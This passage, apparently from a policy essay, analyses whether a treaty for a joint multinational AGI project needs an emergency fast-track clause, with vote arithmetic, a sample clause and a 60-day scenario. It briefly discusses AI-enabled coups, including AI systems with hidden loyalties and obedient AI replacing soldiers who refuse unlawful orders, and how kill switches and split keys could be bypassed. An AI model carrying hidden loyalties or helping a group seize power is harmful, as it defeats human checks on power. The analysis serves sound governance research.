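Two of her other recommendations are more directly relevant to a rival's sudden advance. She would separate the people who track rival projects from the people building AGI, because the builders have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She also wants the project to plan for a coup by its own members, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

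In LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) argues that Congress should ban the US government from using AI in areas especially open to abuse, such as prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. The president could ask for an exception for a particular system, which Congress would grant by passing a law with conditions on who may use the system and for what. Breaking a condition could void the approval. The members of a joint project could similarly approve specific emergency uses in advance, before anyone knows who would gain from them.

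### A dictatorship that expires by cryptography

Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, comes closest to reviving the Roman office. His post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a "Cincinnatus Token", a cryptographic key that gives one "Warden" operational authority for exactly 72 hours. Two governing bodies would have to approve its use by two-thirds majorities, and everyone who voted yes would give up their posts pending the outcome. The system would pick the Warden at random from a sealed list of seven to 20 candidates, which might include an AI system. The Warden could not rewrite the charter, extend the term or give orders that outlast it. Afterwards the Warden would have to appear before an inquiry.

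Some of this is sensible. As in Rome, nobody who declares the emergency can be sure of holding the emergency powers. The rule on giving up posts puts voters at personal risk beforehand, whereas Gross would put officials at risk afterwards.

Assis claims that the design makes the Warden's character irrelevant, and he attributes the same idea to Machiavelli. But Machiavelli thought a dictatorship was safe only if, among other conditions, the people were uncorrupted. Assis himself writes that the office failed once Roman civic virtue had decayed, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that virtue was unnecessary.

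The cryptography has limits too. A key expires only on machines that check it, so the design still depends on whoever controls the machines. An order's effects can also outlast its 72-hour limit. If a Warden published a model's weights in the order's last hour, nobody could recall the copies. Assis would block any act without a way to reverse it, but somebody would have to recognise in advance which acts are irreversible. He says that he has not yet set the thresholds for using the token and that nobody could deploy the scheme today.

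### Who would control the vote

If the fast-track clause let a simple majority of votes declare an emergency, the United States could declare one alone and renew it indefinitely, because it holds 52% of the votes under Forethought's allocation.

A two-thirds requirement looks safer, but the United States could meet it alone if companies, whose shares carry no vote, bought the whole 23% on sale. If companies hold *c* percentage points of the equity, the American share of the votes is:

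52 / (100 − *c*)

This reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22, so other governments could keep the United States below two-thirds by together buying just over one point.

Other governments might have to buy much more, because another 10% of the equity goes to countries in good standing, and those that are not members may have no vote. The draft treaty promises members influence over decisions, but promises non-members only a share of the profits and some other benefits. If that 10% carried no votes, and companies, which also have no votes, held all 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, about 78%. Other governments would need to buy more than 11 of those 23 points to bring the US share below two-thirds.

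Christoph would let no member exercise more than 40% of the voting power in his organisation's assembly. With such a cap, the United States would need partners even for a simple majority. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks the project would not be politically feasible otherwise, so with the cap the project might lose its most important member.

The founders' consent is therefore the only dependable restraint on the United States in this voting system, and a fast-track clause would weaken exactly that restraint. Ackerman's rising thresholds offer one way to limit the damage. With nine founders, they become:

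| Vote | Share required | Founders needed | Founders who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | More than half | 5 | 5 |
| First renewal | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Later renewals | 80% | 8 | 2 |

Only the step from five to six founders would make much difference, because six can already approve any major decision under the ordinary rules if they also hold two-thirds of the votes. If six founders wanted to keep a model running and could not find a seventh, they could end the emergency and pass the same measure in the ordinary way. The treaty could forbid this, but then a government that had once used the emergency clause would find it harder to get its way than one that had never used it. A simpler rule would let five founders start an emergency, which would end automatically unless an ordinary majority took over.

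If any five founders could declare an emergency, the five countries in the Five Eyes alliance could also do it without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Hungary's two-thirds rule was likewise meant to require wider agreement, but Orbán's majority was large enough to meet it alone. A drafter could require at least one vote from outside the alliance.

### Where the comparison with governments breaks down

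In most of the historical cases, courts or governments could still reverse at least part of an emergency measure when it came up for review, for example by freeing a prisoner or refunding a tariff. But a review held 48 hours after a model's weights become public cannot undo the release. An AGI clause should therefore sort emergency measures by whether anyone can stop them, as well as by how long they last. The project can stop running a model in its own data centres, although it cannot take back what people have learned from it. The IMF's closed list of rules that its board may suspend is a useful pattern for such a clause.

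Whoever holds the powers may also grow much stronger during the term. An early Roman dictator had roughly the same army at the end of his six months as at the start, but an AGI project might be using its best model to develop a better one. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the illustrative example of AI that speeds up research 30 times, which could require 30 times as many hours of human oversight. At that speed, a 14-day emergency would contain as much progress as 420 ordinary days, so a limit in days may not be enough. Faster research would do less to weaken a cap on computing power, which would restrict resources somewhat as Congress's 1973 ban on spending for the bombing of Cambodia did.

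The third difference concerns the people who carry out orders. South Korean soldiers and officials helped defeat martial law by stalling or refusing orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three ways AI could help a small group seize power: an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They point out in their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, that even dictators now depend on other people to stay in power.

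O'Keefe makes a similar argument about the American government. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, and they may go to prison for obeying an unlawful order. An AI system built to obey would have neither reason to hesitate, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

An emergency would make this worse, because whoever ran the project would have access to its best model before other members did. Forethought's draft treaty calls for constraints that prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But setting those constraints is a major decision, so a fast-track clause that covered every major decision could be used to remove them. The clause should exclude these constraints, and people from several countries should operate the switches, keys and voting system.

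### How far keys and kill switches help

In Forethought's full design, the founders could physically stop the project's computers. No parliament in the historical cases had this kind of protection. The Reichstag could only vote against a decree, and South Korean legislators had to hope that soldiers would respect their vote.

Splitting the encryption keys protects a model only until someone decrypts it. After that, the founders must rely on the kill switches, and half of the data centres are in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends disconnecting the data centres used for training from outside networks to keep them secure, which she says would rule out shutting them down remotely. A foreign leader who wanted to shut down an American data centre might therefore have to telephone someone inside and ask them to do it.

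If the switches did work and any one leader could use them alone, each founder could end any emergency by itself. It could also demand concessions for leaving the machines on, as Hungary could when EU sanctions came up for renewal. A rival might find it easier to threaten or bribe the weakest of the nine governments than to win the race to AGI.

A clause that needed only five founders would also conflict with the split keys, because decrypting the weights takes six. Engineers could make a second encrypted copy that five founders could open, but those five could then open it at any time, even without an emergency. It would be safer to keep the decryption requirement at six and limit the fast track to models that the project has already decrypted for testing.

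### A sample clause

The following clause is written for Forethought's nine founders. Its numbers are illustrative, and its trigger would need capability thresholds agreed beforehand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends safety policies with similar thresholds to Chinese regulators. The clause does not exempt a model from safety review, as such an exemption would raise separate technical questions.

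1. Five founding members may declare an emergency if together they hold a majority of the votes and at least one of them is outside the Five Eyes. They must first show all nine founders their evidence and an assessment by analysts who do not work for the developers.
2. The declaration must name one model that is already running in the project's data centres, one purpose and a limit on computing power. The founders then draw an administrator by lot from a list that all nine approved in advance. The administrator may not work for a government that voted for the declaration.
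3. The administrator may use the named model inside the project's data centres for the named purpose. Safety tests continue, and the administrator must stop the model if it fails one.
4. Nobody may use the emergency to release or copy model weights, train a successor, or change the alignment targets. Nobody may use it to change any country's shares, votes or standing, or to interfere with the keys and kill switches.
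5. The emergency ends after 14 days, or when the model has used its allowance of computing power if that comes first. Any five founders may end it sooner, whatever their share of the votes.
6. The project may continue to use the model after that only if the members approve it as an ordinary major decision, for up to 30 days at a time. The founders may vote from anywhere. If no vote takes place, for whatever reason, use of the model stops. Nobody may declare another emergency over the same danger for six months.
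7. Staff from at least three founding countries must confirm on site that the model has stopped. If it is still running, any founder may use its kill switch. Before then, a founder may use the switch only if the administrator exceeds these powers.
8. An independent inquiry must report to all members within 60 days of the request for an emergency. Nobody receives immunity in advance.
9. Amending this article requires the consent of all nine founders, and nobody may amend it during an emergency.

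The United States would have to agree before an emergency could begin, because the other members together would not hold a majority of the votes. But the United States could not prolong an emergency if five other founders wanted to end it. The nearest precedents are the IMF's clause and West Germany's rules of 1968, which both make an emergency easier to end than to start.

Requiring unanimity for amendments would let one founder block a change that everyone else considered urgent. The two-thirds rule in Forethought's draft treaty is worse, because that majority could remove any limits it disliked on its emergency powers before acting.

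### From day 0 to day 60

In the rival scenario, five founders including the United States want to deploy a model and the other four refuse. If companies have bought everything on sale, the United States has two-thirds of the votes and needs only the founders' consent. Events might then unfold as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | American analysts report that a rival is weeks away from automating most AI research. The United States shares the evidence and requests an emergency. |
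| 2 | Independent analysts find the warning plausible but cannot confirm the timing. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan vote for an emergency, and the other four founders vote against. It begins. |
| 3 | The administrator sets the model to work on AI research inside the data centres. The safety tests continue. |
| 10 | The United States asks to train a successor. The clause forbids this, and an ordinary vote gets five founders when it needs six. |
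| 16 | The 14 days end. To keep using the model, its supporters need a sixth founder. |
| 17 | If they did not find one, staff from three countries confirm that the model has stopped. If South Korea changed its mind, the model runs until day 46. |
| 46 | An extension again needs six founders. Without them, the model stops. |
| 60 | The inquiry reports whether the warning was accurate, what the model did and whether anyone exceeded their powers. |

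The vote on day 16 would be harder to win if governments, instead of companies, had bought the shares for sale. If the eight junior founders held equal stakes and every share carried a vote, the United States and five of them would have about 61.4% of the votes and would need another 5.3 points from other members.

If the warning was right and no sixth founder agrees, the project gets just two weeks of limited use and may lose its lead. The clause could avoid this serious drawback only by letting five founders continue without limit, which would abolish the veto in the cases that matter most. If the warning was wrong, the project has run a model for two weeks before its tests were complete. It has not released the model or trained a successor, although the United States may still have learned a good deal.

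The clause could not physically stop the United States from ignoring the deadline on day 16 in its own data centres, but it would make the breach obvious. An American engineer told to keep the model running would know whether six founders had approved an extension. Similar clarity may have helped in Seoul. It would help less if AI systems had taken over the engineers' work.

The four founders who voted against the emergency would also be able to break the clause by using their kill switches on day 3. Each side would therefore have to trust the other to accept losing a vote, or at least to fear the consequences of refusing.

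### The case for having no clause

Nine governments can vote within a day, and the nine in this scenario have already voted, so slow procedure isn't holding the project back. This clause would overrule members who had considered the question and said no, whereas the Roman dictatorship was a remedy for delay.

If speed were the only concern, the treaty could address it without taking away anyone's veto. It could require a meeting within 24 hours of a request, as Uniting for Peace does at the United Nations. Members could also approve some emergency uses in advance, on O'Keefe's model.

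Forethought's reasons for wanting a joint project also count against a fast-track clause. One of its main hopes is that a large lead over rivals would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion, when Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. A clause that made it easier to speed up whenever the lead seemed to shrink would make slowing down harder. The pandemic data on permissive emergency clauses are not encouraging either.

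Supporters of a clause can reply that a frightened government may not accept the refusal. The United States, with half of the data centres, could carry on alone. Under Gross's model, it would break the rule openly and then ask for approval, but that works only while the people judging it are free to refuse. They might not be free to do so after one country had controlled AGI alone for several months.

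If the treaty offers no lawful way round the veto, a majority may also find its own, with fewer restrictions than the treaty would have set, as the EU's governments did with Article 122. The sample clause would let a frightened government act lawfully for two weeks, and everyone else would know the date on which it must stop.

Whether this is enough depends on what the frightened government expects. If it is sure that no sixth founder will ever agree, it may break the treaty on day 0 or day 16, and the clause will delay the break by two weeks at most. The delay could still matter, because the first intelligence about a rival is likely to be uncertain and better evidence may persuade one side or the other.

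A clause this narrow is probably worth having if the treaty also protects the founders' consent, the kill switches and the split keys. Forethought's draft treaty includes none of these protections, so the other founders would need to get their veto into the treaty before discussing when to suspend that veto.
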